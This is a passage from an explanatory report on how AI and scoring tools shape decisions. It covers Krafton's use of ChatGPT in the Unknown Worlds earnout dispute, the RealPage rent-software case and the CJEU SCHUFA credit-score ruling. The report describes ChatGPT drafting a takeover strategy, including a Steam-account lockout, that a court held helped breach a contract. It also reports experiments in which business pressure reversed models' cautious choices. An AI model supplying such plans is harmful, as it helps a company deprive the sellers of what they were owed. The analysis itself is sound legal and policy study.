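- lock down the rights to publish on consoles and on Steam, the largest store for the studio's PC games, as well as access to the game's code;
- prepare legal memoranda, log all communications and consult outside experts;
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements in case they left;
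- combine legal and financial pressure with softer incentives, so that moderates in the studio could argue for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. On June 10 it sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to leading the game's development. Two days later it posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely claimed they were considering the invitation. It also took control of the studio's Steam account, which left Gill with no practical way to release the game.

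Gill now had to negotiate, and the two sides discussed a buyout. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on June 27, "It might actually be easier to just do a takeover." Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton sent all three leaders dismissal letters and removed them from the studio's board. The new board resolved that nobody could release the game without its approval.

### What the court decided

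Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the studio's former shareholders. On March 16, 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing the three leaders without Cause and by seizing operational control.

The dismissal letters gave one reason, that the three intended to release the game prematurely. Krafton dropped this reason during the lawsuit and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had copied company files in bulk. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles, and that its finance staff had processed their pay cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. She held that the copying was wrong, and the founders alone had taken more than 170,000 files. But she found that they and Gill had acted to protect the studio's work, and the contract required an intention to deceive. She concluded that Krafton's new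 reasons were a pretext and that its real concern had been the money.

Will reinstated Gill, returned the Steam account and the launch decision to him, and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of his absence. She didn't reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore operational control. She also didn't give the three their board seats back, because Krafton, as sole shareholder, could elect whichever directors it wanted.

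The ruling did not depend on Kim's use of AI. Dhanawade and colleagues note that the opinion sets no new legal standard for using AI, and Krafton would also have broken the contract if Kim had bought the same plan from a consultant. The business judgment rule didn't apply because the sellers were enforcing a contract, not questioning how carefully Krafton's directors had acted.

Will left damages for a second phase, including whether Krafton had acted mainly to deprive the sellers of the earnout. Within days of the ruling, the studio announced a May launch (Palumbo, 2026, *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO, Restore Steam Access*). The game sold 4 million copies in early access, according to *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026), while the two sides continued to fight over the launch. They settled before the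 second phase was decided, and Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to the studio's entire staff. The settlement became public on July 1, 2026. *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) treats it as the end of the dispute, so a ruling on damages or an appeal now seems unlikely.

Gill resigned as part of the settlement. The chief executive who used ChatGPT was Kim, not Gill, though the headline of The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses after CEO who used ChatGPT* (2026) is easy to misread. The size of the payment is less certain. Wccftech's *Krafton will have to pay 250 million bonus to Subnautica 2 dev* cites a Korean newspaper, which reported from its own sources that Krafton agreed to pay the full $250 million. If so, the campaign cost Krafton more than the $191.8 million its finance staff had forecast.

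### Whose plan was it?

ChatGPT would rank low on the ten-level scale of automation because it only suggested actions, which Kim or his staff had to carry out. By that measure, it gave only decision support. But it is harder here to apply the test of influence from the sprinkler order, which is whether a different output would have led to a different result.

ChatGPT arguably shaped what Krafton did. Before he consulted it, Kim had complained about the contract, raised the possibility of a delay and considered dismissals. Within weeks, Krafton had a task force, a public message, a file of legal materials and a way to stop the launch without the studio's consent. Will traces the task force to ChatGPT's suggestion and says ChatGPT also recommended the Steam lockout. The lockout brought Gill into negotiations and was part of the seizure of control that Will held to be a breach. If ChatGPT had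 instead proposed offering the sellers a longer earnout period in return for a later launch, the events of June might have gone differently.

Some evidence supports the other reading, that Kim used the chatbot to serve an aim he already had. On May 20 he asked about delaying the game, and he was considering dismissals before the chat about canceling the earnout. In that chat ChatGPT gave him much the same discouraging answer as Maria Park had. He followed neither, though an executive who simply deferred to the software would have stopped there.

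Some of the plan may also be older than ChatGPT's strategy. On June 4 Yoon circulated next steps he had discussed with Kim, including a draft announcement suggesting that the game would be late and that the founders hadn't worked on it. Will doesn't date the strategy exactly, but she describes Yoon's draft first. The part of the strategy she quotes doesn't mention dismissing anyone. Yoon proposed the final takeover, and Kim approved it with a three-word reply.

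Kim wrote to Maria Park, "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out." The words "now" and "starts" suggest that ChatGPT's earlier answers may have been more encouraging. If so, they might have strengthened his belief that he could avoid paying. Kim deleted the chat, so nobody can check what the earlier answers were.

The surviving evidence suggests that Kim and his colleagues chose the aim and decided on the dismissals, while ChatGPT supplied part of the method. The method wasn't very original. Anyone who understood the earnout formula could see that delay would save Krafton money, and controlling the Steam account was an obvious way to cause a delay. ChatGPT probably made the campaign quicker and better organized, but it's hard to believe that Kim would have paid quietly without it.

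### How a proposal can narrow a choice

Taejin Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives a more general account of how a tool that only proposes can gain influence. (He works at the Bank for International Settlements and isn't Krafton's Maria Park.) A language model can give a manager a complete course of action with reasons attached, whereas a forecast gives her one fact to weigh. A complete proposal is tempting when she has little time. Once managers routinely receive such proposals, he argues, decision support begins to work as "delegated judgement".

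He borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that chooses the options and describes their trade-offs can acquire real authority even though a manager approves every decision.

The wording of Kim's strategy shows how this could happen. The contract gave the launch decision to the studio's leaders, but "securing control points" makes taking it from them sound like guarding something Krafton already owned. The quoted recommendations also leave out the simplest response to a failed negotiation, which was to let the launch go ahead and pay whatever the contract required. A manager working through such a list will think about which steps to take and in what order, and may stop asking whether to take any. However, the premise that paying in full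 was unacceptable almost certainly came from Kim, which narrowed the choice before ChatGPT added the details.

Taejin Park is more concerned with limits that the user doesn't choose. Developers train commercial models toward values such as safety and honesty, and this training restricts what the models will recommend, however a company words its requests. To measure the effect, he gave language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue and monitor it. He ran each dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' demands, a financial crisis and competition.

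With neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude chose the cautious option every time. Pressure reversed GPT's majority answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. He also tested Meta's Llama before and after this kind of training, counting only dilemmas in which it had initially chosen the cautious option. Pressure reversed its answer in 20 of 30 cases before the training and in 5 of 57 after it.

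His model explains why strong defaults are hard to shift. If a system picks the cautious option with probability *p*, lowering that probability to 50% requires a change of at least ½ ln[1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))], as measured by a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The minimum is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%. A manager who gets the same advice each time she rewords her question may take this for confirmation, when the developer's training has made any other answer unlikely.

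These limits didn't protect the sellers of Unknown Worlds. In the experiments, no kind of pressure reversed GPT's majority answer in a dilemma about honesty, yet ChatGPT wrote Kim a plan for shutting out the people who had the right to launch the game. The two results are compatible because the experiments gave the model a cautious option, whereas someone who requests a "no-deal" strategy takes the conflict as given and asks how to win it. The experiments tested only models, so they can't show how readily an executive accepts a model's proposals.

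Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes another way an executive can lose control of a decision he formally makes. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarizes it, and a manager turns the summary into a briefing. By the time an executive approves the result, the doubts and assumptions have dropped out. Hill calls this a "formation–authorisation gap". The proposal is theoretical and has no data of its own. It doesn't fit Kim, who heard the main objection from both Maria Park and ChatGPT, but it might fit Yoon if he received the strategy without its most important caveat, the earlier answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

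### Chat records as evidence

Executives rarely leave a record of how they arrived at an idea. Board minutes and purchase records show only the vote and the order, but a chat log can preserve earlier stages, including the question an executive asked, the answers he disliked and what he asked next.

The court had only parts of such a record. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The discouraging answer is known because he complained about it to Maria Park, and the strategy survived because he shared it with Yoon. Will's opinion quotes none of Kim's prompts, which would be the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. "What are our options under this contract?" and "How do we take control of the studio?" might produce similar plans, but if Kim asked the second question, he would already have decided to take over.

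Dhanawade and colleagues write that the court relied on the chats to show that Krafton's reasons were a pretext. This slightly overstates the chats' importance, because the messages between people would have been damaging enough without them. In her discussion of pretext, Will quotes Maria Park's warning and Kim's reply but cites ChatGPT's strategy in a footnote.

Their practical advice is still sound. Conversations with a chatbot may not be confidential in the way a client's conversations with a lawyer are, an opponent may be able to obtain them, and deleting them can make matters worse. If Kim had put the same questions to Krafton's lawyers, the sellers might never have seen the answers.

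Partial records can also mislead. Kim would appear to have ignored sensible advice if only ChatGPT's discouraging answer had survived, while the strategy alone would make Krafton look like a company taking instructions from a machine.

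## Rent-setting software and recommendations accepted by default

Unlike Changhan Kim, who had to ask ChatGPT for a plan, landlords who use revenue-management software automatically get a new recommended rent every morning for each type of apartment they have to fill. Airlines and hotels were early users of such software, which adjusts prices as seats and rooms sell. RealPage, a Texas company, sells it for apartment buildings. The U.S. Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants.

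The U.S. Department of Justice and its co-plaintiffs alleged that RealPage's rent-setting software replaced competition between landlords with coordination, partly through features that made a recommended rent hard to refuse. The department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, reprints the amended complaint, which describes those features in detail. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and because it settled with the department, no trial between the two will test the allegations.

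### From lease data to a daily rent

According to the complaint, landlords used RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), to price about 3 million apartments. Each landlord's leasing records went to RealPage every night, including signed rents, discounts, renewals and the number of people who had visited or applied. Other RealPage products supplied data on more than 16 million apartments. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software.

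A landlord sorts similar apartments into groups called floor plans, such as all two-bedroom units of a certain size. The software then forecasts how many apartments in each group will be empty in the coming weeks and how many people will apply. It recommends a higher rent if leasing is ahead of the forecast and a lower one if leasing is behind. To choose the size of the change, it estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price.

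The department alleges that the software used competitors' private data at nearly every step. It picked out nearby buildings with similar floor plans and rents, and calculated a market minimum and maximum from their signed leases. It wouldn't recommend a rent below the minimum, but it could recommend one above the maximum. Even when a building was filling as forecast, the software would recommend an increase if rents at the competing buildings had gone up.

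Each morning a property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's or enter a different one. The software then converted the floor plan's rent into a price for each apartment, based on factors such as the view, how long the unit had stood empty and when the lease would end. It charged more for lease lengths that would end in a month when too many other leases did, so that the landlord wouldn't have many empty units at once. This adjustment could only raise a price, and it also took competitors' expiring leases into account if the landlord had switched on a setting that RealPage strongly recommended. It applied whatever rent the manager had chosen that morning, so even a manager who overrode every recommendation would have quoted rents that the software had adjusted.

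### What it cost to refuse

Managers could accept many recommended rents at once but had to refuse them one at a time, with "specific business commentary" for each refusal. A manager who disagreed with the recommended rents for ten of her 30 floor plans therefore had to write ten explanations. RealPage told managers that preferring another price wasn't enough and that they needed a fact the model couldn't take into account, such as building work on the property. Keeping yesterday's rent also counted as a refusal and required an explanation.

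The property manager's comments went to a pricing adviser, who at most landlords worked for RealPage. RealPage asked managers to finish by 9:30. The adviser then accepted the agreed rents within an hour and took any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, typically her boss. At three minutes a comment, refusing ten recommendations would take her half an hour and might lead to an awkward phone call, while accepting all 30 would take a few seconds. She would also gain little from being right, since the rent goes to the landlord. One client complained to RealPage that the design made it "hard to do anything but" accept.

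The landlord's regional manager made the final decision in these disputes, which supports RealPage's position that its clients set their own rents. But the procedure alerted that manager only to refusals, so a property manager who accepted a bad recommendation without reading it would never have to defend it.

With automatic acceptance, the manager no longer had to make a choice each morning. By default, the software put a recommendation into effect if it changed the rent by no more than 3% in a day and 8% in a week. For a $2,000 apartment, that is $60 a day and $160 a week. A recommendation of $2,100 would therefore wait for the manager, unless the landlord had turned on partial acceptance, which would automatically raise the rent to $2,060. Landlords could change these limits or turn automatic acceptance off.

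The complaint quotes internal guidance telling RealPage's staff to confirm that automatic acceptance was on when a new client joined. Training material described a plan to build clients' trust until they let automatic acceptance run with very wide limits. If a client didn't want it, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%. The software could then accept nothing, so rents didn't change, but the adviser now only had to persuade the client to widen the limits.

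The department concludes that a landlord who enables the feature "functionally delegates pricing authority to RealPage" within the limits. That seems right. Nobody at the landlord helps decide the particular price, so the process is automated decision-making within those limits, whereas a person still has to decide on larger changes. The landlord contributes the limits if it thought about them, but if it kept the defaults, RealPage chose those too.

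Clients who used RealPage's advisers also agreed to pay leasing agents in a way that encouraged revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. A manager who filled her building at lower rents would look worse on that measure, even if the owner would have preferred a full building.

RealPage has said publicly that landlords are free to accept or reject the software's recommendations. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, told The Real Deal (2025) that the company helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions". A 2022 investigation by ProPublica led dozens of tenants to sue. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had brought lower rents and fewer vacancies.

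Making refusals harder also has an ordinary management purpose. A property manager who sees three empty apartments may panic and cut every rent in the building, and at least one client valued the advisers because they stopped managers from acting on emotion. A single landlord that restrains its staff this way is only supervising them. But renters benefit when a nervous manager cuts rents, and fewer of those cuts will happen if most landlords in a neighborhood restrain their managers with the same software.

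### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By this measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. The complaint adds that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

Under RealPage's definition, if the software recommends $2,000, a final rent of $1,985 counts as an acceptance and one of $1,975 as a rejection, although the manager made only a minor change in both cases. One RealPage employee thought that the gap between the recommended and final rents was a better measure of the software's influence than a count of acceptances.

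The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040. A manager who ignores the software and keeps yesterday's rent is still within 2% of the recommendation. As long as each recommendation is within 5% of the current rent, she could leave every rent unchanged and the department would still count her as close to the software. To show that the software influenced rents, the department would have to compare the final rents with what managers would have charged without it.

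A low acceptance rate can also mislead, because the previous day's rent may have come from an earlier recommendation. The following week, the software recommends raising the rent of a $2,000 apartment to $2,120.

| Day | Recommended rent | What the manager does | Final rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2,040 | Accepts | $2,040 |
| Tuesday | $2,080 | Keeps yesterday's rent | $2,040 |
| Wednesday | $2,080 | Accepts | $2,080 |
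| Thursday | $2,120 | Keeps yesterday's rent | $2,080 |
| Friday | $2,120 | Accepts | $2,120 |

She accepted only three of the five recommendations, but by Friday the rent was the same as if she had accepted them all. Her refusals saved a tenant who signed on Tuesday or Thursday $40 a month, but made no difference to one who signed on Friday.

### A thousand recommendations, 900 accepted

As with the sprinkler orders, even an accurate acceptance rate can't show whether staff used their judgment. Two offices might each receive 1,000 recommended rents and accept 900. At each, 100 of the recommendations might be mistakes that a careful manager with local knowledge would have changed, perhaps because a noisy building site has just opened next door.

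| | Mistakes changed | Mistakes accepted | Sound rents changed | Sound rents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 |
| Second office | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |

The first office caught 90% of the mistakes. The second caught 10%, the same share it would have caught by changing 100 rents at random. Its staff may have changed rents to look independent, or changed whichever ones were at the top of the screen. In a third office, automatic acceptance might have put 900 rents into effect before anyone arrived. A conscientious manager would then have examined and changed the other 100, but nobody would have reviewed the 900.

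In practice no one has a list of the 100 mistakes, because there is no correct rent for an auditor to look up. Software logs can help if they record whether each rent was accepted automatically, in bulk or individually, and how long the manager had it open. If 900 acceptances took her four minutes, she didn't examine them. A long time on the screen proves less, since she may have been doing something else.

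A landlord could get better evidence by asking managers to write down the rent they would set for a sample of apartments before they see the software's recommendation. An auditor could then check whether they moved toward the recommendation afterward, and whether they had a reason. The landlord could also insert 20 altered recommendations, each 10% too high, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching tenants. Staff who change 18 of them are using their judgment, while staff who accept 18 are treating the false rents just like the real ones.

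An easier test uses the retraining of AIRM's models, which RealPage generally did three or four times a year. If the recommendation for a floor plan jumps by $80 the day after retraining, although nothing has changed at the building or nearby, and the final rent also jumps by $80, the software's output determined the rent.

The comments that RealPage demanded for refusals would be useful here as well, but they don't explain why managers accept recommendations. If a manager refused 100 of 1,000 recommendations, an auditor would find no explanation for the 900 she accepted. A landlord could instead ask for a one-sentence explanation for a random sample of rents, including both those the manager accepted and those she refused. Accepting a recommendation would then save her no time, and the landlord would learn something about why she accepts them.

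### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice announced their settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. Several terms in the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) address the pressure to accept recommendations. RealPage may offer automatic acceptance only if each client sets its own limits. It may not discourage or impede refusals "in any way", reward clients for accepting, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept. The software must let clients allow recommendations below the market range to the same extent as recommendations above it. The law firm Reed Smith connects this rule to a common complaint that pricing software lets prices rise more easily than they fall.

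Other terms restrict the data RealPage can use. Its software may no longer calculate rents using private data from buildings with other owners, with a narrow exception for new buildings that have too little history of their own. RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in force. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor is to check compliance.

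Under the judgment, pricing advisers may still discuss rents with each client, as long as they rely only on public data or that client's own data. Landlords may also keep records in the software of why they refused a recommendation, so a landlord could presumably still require its managers to give a written reason for every refusal. Property managers might then feel the same pressure to accept recommendations, even though it would no longer come from RealPage.

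A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It doesn't bind the states that had sued alongside the department, and Perlman reported on October 1 that the court had refused to dismiss their claims against RealPage (2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). In a separate case brought by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several state enforcers have appealed settlements in the private litigation because these could block them from seeking damages, and 25 other states support them (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*).

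Opinions differ on how much the federal settlement achieved. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, tells landlords that they can mostly carry on as before. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham in Common Dreams, arguing that landlords who set rents from shared public data are still fixing prices. Both are partly right about the data, since RealPage had already begun letting clients exclude private data in 2024. They pay less attention to the rules on refusing recommendations, which could matter more to a property manager's daily work.

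### Hotels that could say no

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached a conclusion more favorable to pricing software. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had sued Cendyn, a software company, and several hotel operators that licensed its programs. The programs recommended room rates, which the hotels could reject. The trial judge dismissed the case without hearing evidence, and the guests appealed only on the theory that the licenses between Cendyn and the hotels, taken together, restrained trade.

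The court held that the licenses did not restrain trade. They didn't require any hotel to charge the recommended rate or prevent it from undercutting nearby hotels. In the court's view, competitors don't restrain trade merely by each buying the same product from the same seller.

The appeal was too narrow to settle whether recommendations are lawful as long as nobody has to follow them. The guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, or that Cendyn's software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Agreement and shared data are central to the RealPage complaint, which alleges that landlords knowingly supplied their private data for use in setting their competitors' rents and expected their prices to move together.

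Being free to refuse a recommended price isn't a complete defense if competitors have an agreement. In *Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960), the same appeals court held that car dealers had illegally fixed prices by adopting a common list price, although each dealer could bargain with customers and sell for less. Competitors who agree on a starting price can weaken competition even if few sales take place at that price. So RealPage's acceptance rate of 40% to 50% is good evidence that managers used their own judgment, but it doesn't refute the charge of coordination.

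### Two state laws

California and New York have since passed laws on pricing algorithms, and they treat the freedom to refuse a recommended price very differently. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately forbids doing so if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price.

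The second rule targets the pressure to accept, but AB 325 doesn't define coercion. A contract that fined landlords for refusing a recommendation would presumably count as coercion. A compulsory comment box or a default setting that clients can turn off is much less certain to count. A court might consider these mere inconveniences, even though they could change more rents in a year than a threat the software company never carries out.

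New York's law, in force since December 15, 2025, applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects information such as rents from two or more landlords, analyzes it and recommends rents or lease terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations are in effect treated as colluding, whether or not anyone pressed them to accept. This makes the law simpler to enforce, because prosecutors don't have to establish how hard it was to refuse. But the law also applies to a manager who studies each recommendation and accepts it because she agrees. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are constitutionally protected speech. The company is thus presenting its software as an adviser whose clients make their own decisions.

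### Automation inside one company

The test in competition law is whether rival companies have coordinated, which only partly settles who decided. A company can hand its pricing to software without coordinating with anyone. Amazon did much of this in the 2010s with a program called Hands off the Wheel, which Spencer Soper described for Bloomberg in 2018 and Alex Kantrowitz in his book *Always Day One* (2020). Amazon's retail managers had forecast demand for their products, ordered stock, set prices and negotiated with suppliers. The company gradually moved these tasks to software and discouraged managers from overriding it. Many of the managers moved to other jobs, some of them working on the tools that had taken over their old tasks.

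Amazon had a plausible reason to discourage managers' corrections, because doing so reduces wasted stock if the corrections make forecasts worse on average. RealPage allegedly reduced property managers' influence in much the same way, but Amazon's forecasts and orders were its own, and an employer may generally decide which tasks its staff perform. Whether the managers still exercised any judgment is a matter for Amazon and its shareholders, and competition law has little bearing on it.

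In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) lists eleven requirements, most of them about rivals' data, contact with competitors and inspections. None requires a person to review rents, so Willow Bridge could let its own software set every rent, as long as the software didn't use other companies' private data or pool data from different owners.

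By contrast, a property manager at Cortland, another of the landlords in the case, sought outside evidence in 2021 before deciding what to do about YieldStar's recommendations. According to the complaint, the manager phoned two competitors for their rents on two- and three-bedroom apartments. By the standards of decision support this was a conscientious review, but the department cites the calls as an example of competitors sharing information they should have kept to themselves.

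## A credit score that settles the loan

In consumer lending, one company often calculates how likely an applicant is to repay and another grants or refuses the loan, so each can claim that the other made the decision. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, faced this problem when a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which on December 7, 2023, interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's rule on automated decisions about individuals, for the first time.

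### A score of 85.96%

SCHUFA collects data about consumers and sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each will behave as others in the group have. OQ's score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). On its face, this means that about 14 in 100 people like her would fail to pay, but the score doesn't show whether she would be one of them.

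OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

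### Three conditions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court treats this as a prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody complains. Its judgment, reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, divides the rule into three conditions.

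There must be a decision, a word the GDPR doesn't define. The Court read it broadly, relying on the regulation's preamble, which says a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the word could also cover calculating a person's creditworthiness.

The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. If the Court had examined the lender's refusal, it would have had to ask what the lender's staff contributed. Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision. The judgment doesn't mention an employee, and the result didn't depend on whether one was involved. Many companies had assumed that having a person make the final decision would keep them outside Article 22.

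Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. A SCHUFA score affects a loan application only when a lender uses it, so the Court had to consider what lenders do with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The EU judges reasoned that such a score plays "a determining role" in lending and therefore affects the applicant significantly. They held that producing a score is automated decision-making if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

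Genicot notes that the Court seems to have swapped two of the conditions. It discussed the importance of credit when asking whether there was a decision, and the lender's dependence on the score when asking about effects. OQ would have won either way. But on this reasoning SCHUFA's calculation counts as a decision only because of how the lender behaves, and for that the Court relied on a single finding by the Wiesbaden court. The EU judges didn't test this finding, since their task in such cases is to interpret EU law for national courts. The judgment contains no refusal rates. If Wiesbaden had found that banks lend to a third of low scorers, the Court might have decided differently.

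### Why the Court didn't stop at the lender

SCHUFA's position is close to how people ordinarily talk about decisions. A thermometer doesn't decide that a child will miss school, even in a family that keeps every feverish child at home. Lenders also choose their own cutoffs. If one lender requires 90% and another 85%, OQ fails at the first and passes at the second with the same SCHUFA score. The outcome therefore depends on both the score and the lender's cutoff.

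The Court answered by looking at OQ's rights under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets a person subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ couldn't demand this from SCHUFA. The lender couldn't help her much either, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. She would have fewer rights than if the lender had done its own scoring. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and warned that companies could use it to get around Article 22.

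This is a good argument for giving OQ an explanation, but it doesn't establish that SCHUFA made the decision. A legislature could require agencies to explain every score, whatever the buyer does with it. Genicot points out that the American Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them. The EU judges were applying the GDPR, which ties the right to an explanation of the logic to automated decisions. To give OQ that right against SCHUFA, which had the information, they had to find that SCHUFA had made an automated decision.

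This had a large consequence for SCHUFA, because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract between the person and "a data controller" (a company that determines how and why to use the data), authorized by national or EU law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The contract exception fits SCHUFA awkwardly because it has no contract with the people it scores, though it might argue that the lender's contract is enough.

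Another possible legal basis was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. But that section regulates how companies use scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorize an agency to produce them. The EU Court left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but held that any national law authorizing such decisions must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Treating the score as a decision therefore did more than give OQ a right to information. It also meant that SCHUFA needed legal permission for its main product.

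### Two lenders, one score

The ruling is easier to understand with an example. Two lenders buy the same score from the same agency, and over a year each receives 1,000 applications from people who score below 90%. The first lender refuses 980 of them. The second has loan officers read the applicants' payslips and bank statements, and refuses 550.

The first lender fits the Court's description of refusal "in almost all cases". Its 20 exceptions show that somebody there can overrule the score, but the agency has probably still made a decision under Article 22. According to the National Law Review, a score counts as a decision if it makes a person ineligible in practice. The second lender appears to treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, so in that case the agency probably hasn't made a decision under Article 22.

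One applicant to both lenders has a score of 84% because the agency has mistakenly recorded someone else's unpaid debt under her name.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers refused | 98% | 55% |
| What happens to her application | The lender almost certainly refuses it | An officer may notice that her bank statements don't fit the debt |
| Is the agency's score a decision? | Yes, on the Court's reasoning | Probably not |
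| What she can demand from the agency | Her data, a correction, an explanation of the logic and, under the exceptions, human intervention | Her data and a correction |

The agency calculated both scores on the same day using the same false debt. If the second lender also refuses her, she has no clear right under Article 22 to learn how much that debt lowered her score.

Like landlords' acceptance rates, these refusal rates don't measure influence, because low scorers may have low incomes or large debts that would lead a lender to refuse many of them anyway. The second lender could check by giving its officers the files of 200 low scorers with the scores removed. With the scores visible, the officers refuse 110, or 55%. If they refuse 100 without the scores, the score has added only five percentage points. If they refuse 20, the score accounts for most of the refusals, and the lender relies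 heavily on it even though its officers read every payslip. A rate of 98% can overstate the score's influence, for example if the first lender accepts only people with very high incomes and would have refused nearly all the same applicants without a score.

The expressions "almost all cases", "a determining role" and "draws strongly" don't set the same standard, and the Court gave no percentage. A lender that refused 75% of low scorers, for example, might draw strongly on the score without refusing in almost all cases.

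It is also uncertain whether a court should look at a lender's general practice or at one refusal. A hurried officer at the second lender may refuse an applicant on her score alone, even though his colleagues read the files carefully. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, had proposed a rule for lenders that draw strongly on a score "in accordance with consistent practice". The Court left those words out of its answer. An applicant could therefore argue that one careless refusal is enough, but the finding about "almost all cases" concerned general practice.

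### What a supplier can know about its customers

The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making in advance, so an agency must know beforehand whether its score will count as a decision. But that depends on what a lender does with the score, which the agency can see only after calculating it. Genicot, who credits this objection to Binns and Veale, therefore thinks the ruling will be hard to apply.

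The agency could ask every lender to report how many applicants it refuses at each score, or it could forbid lenders in its contracts to refuse anyone on the score alone. The reports would at least show the agency which customers resemble the first lender. The ban would achieve little unless somebody checked that lenders obeyed it, and even then a lender could comply by having an officer glance at a payslip.

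Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. Applicants would then have the same rights at both lenders, and the agency could use one procedure for everyone. But the agency would need a legal basis under Article 22 even for scores that lenders hardly use. A score that nobody opened would also count as a decision, which takes the word far beyond its ordinary meaning.

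Under the ruling, an agency that makes its scores more accurate becomes more likely to count as making decisions, because lenders are more likely to follow accurate scores. An agency whose scores are so poor that lenders ignore them would fall outside Article 22. This makes sense if the purpose is to regulate influence over people's lives, but an agency can acquire new duties without changing anything it does, simply because lenders start to rely more on its scores.

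The Court's answer covers credit agencies that score people's ability to pay. Its reasoning extends to other scores, because a landlord can follow a tenant-screening score as closely as a bank follows SCHUFA's. Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and employment. The score must still seriously affect a person, so the ruling is unlikely to affect a company that sells predictions of who will like a garden catalog, even if its customers follow every prediction.

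### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

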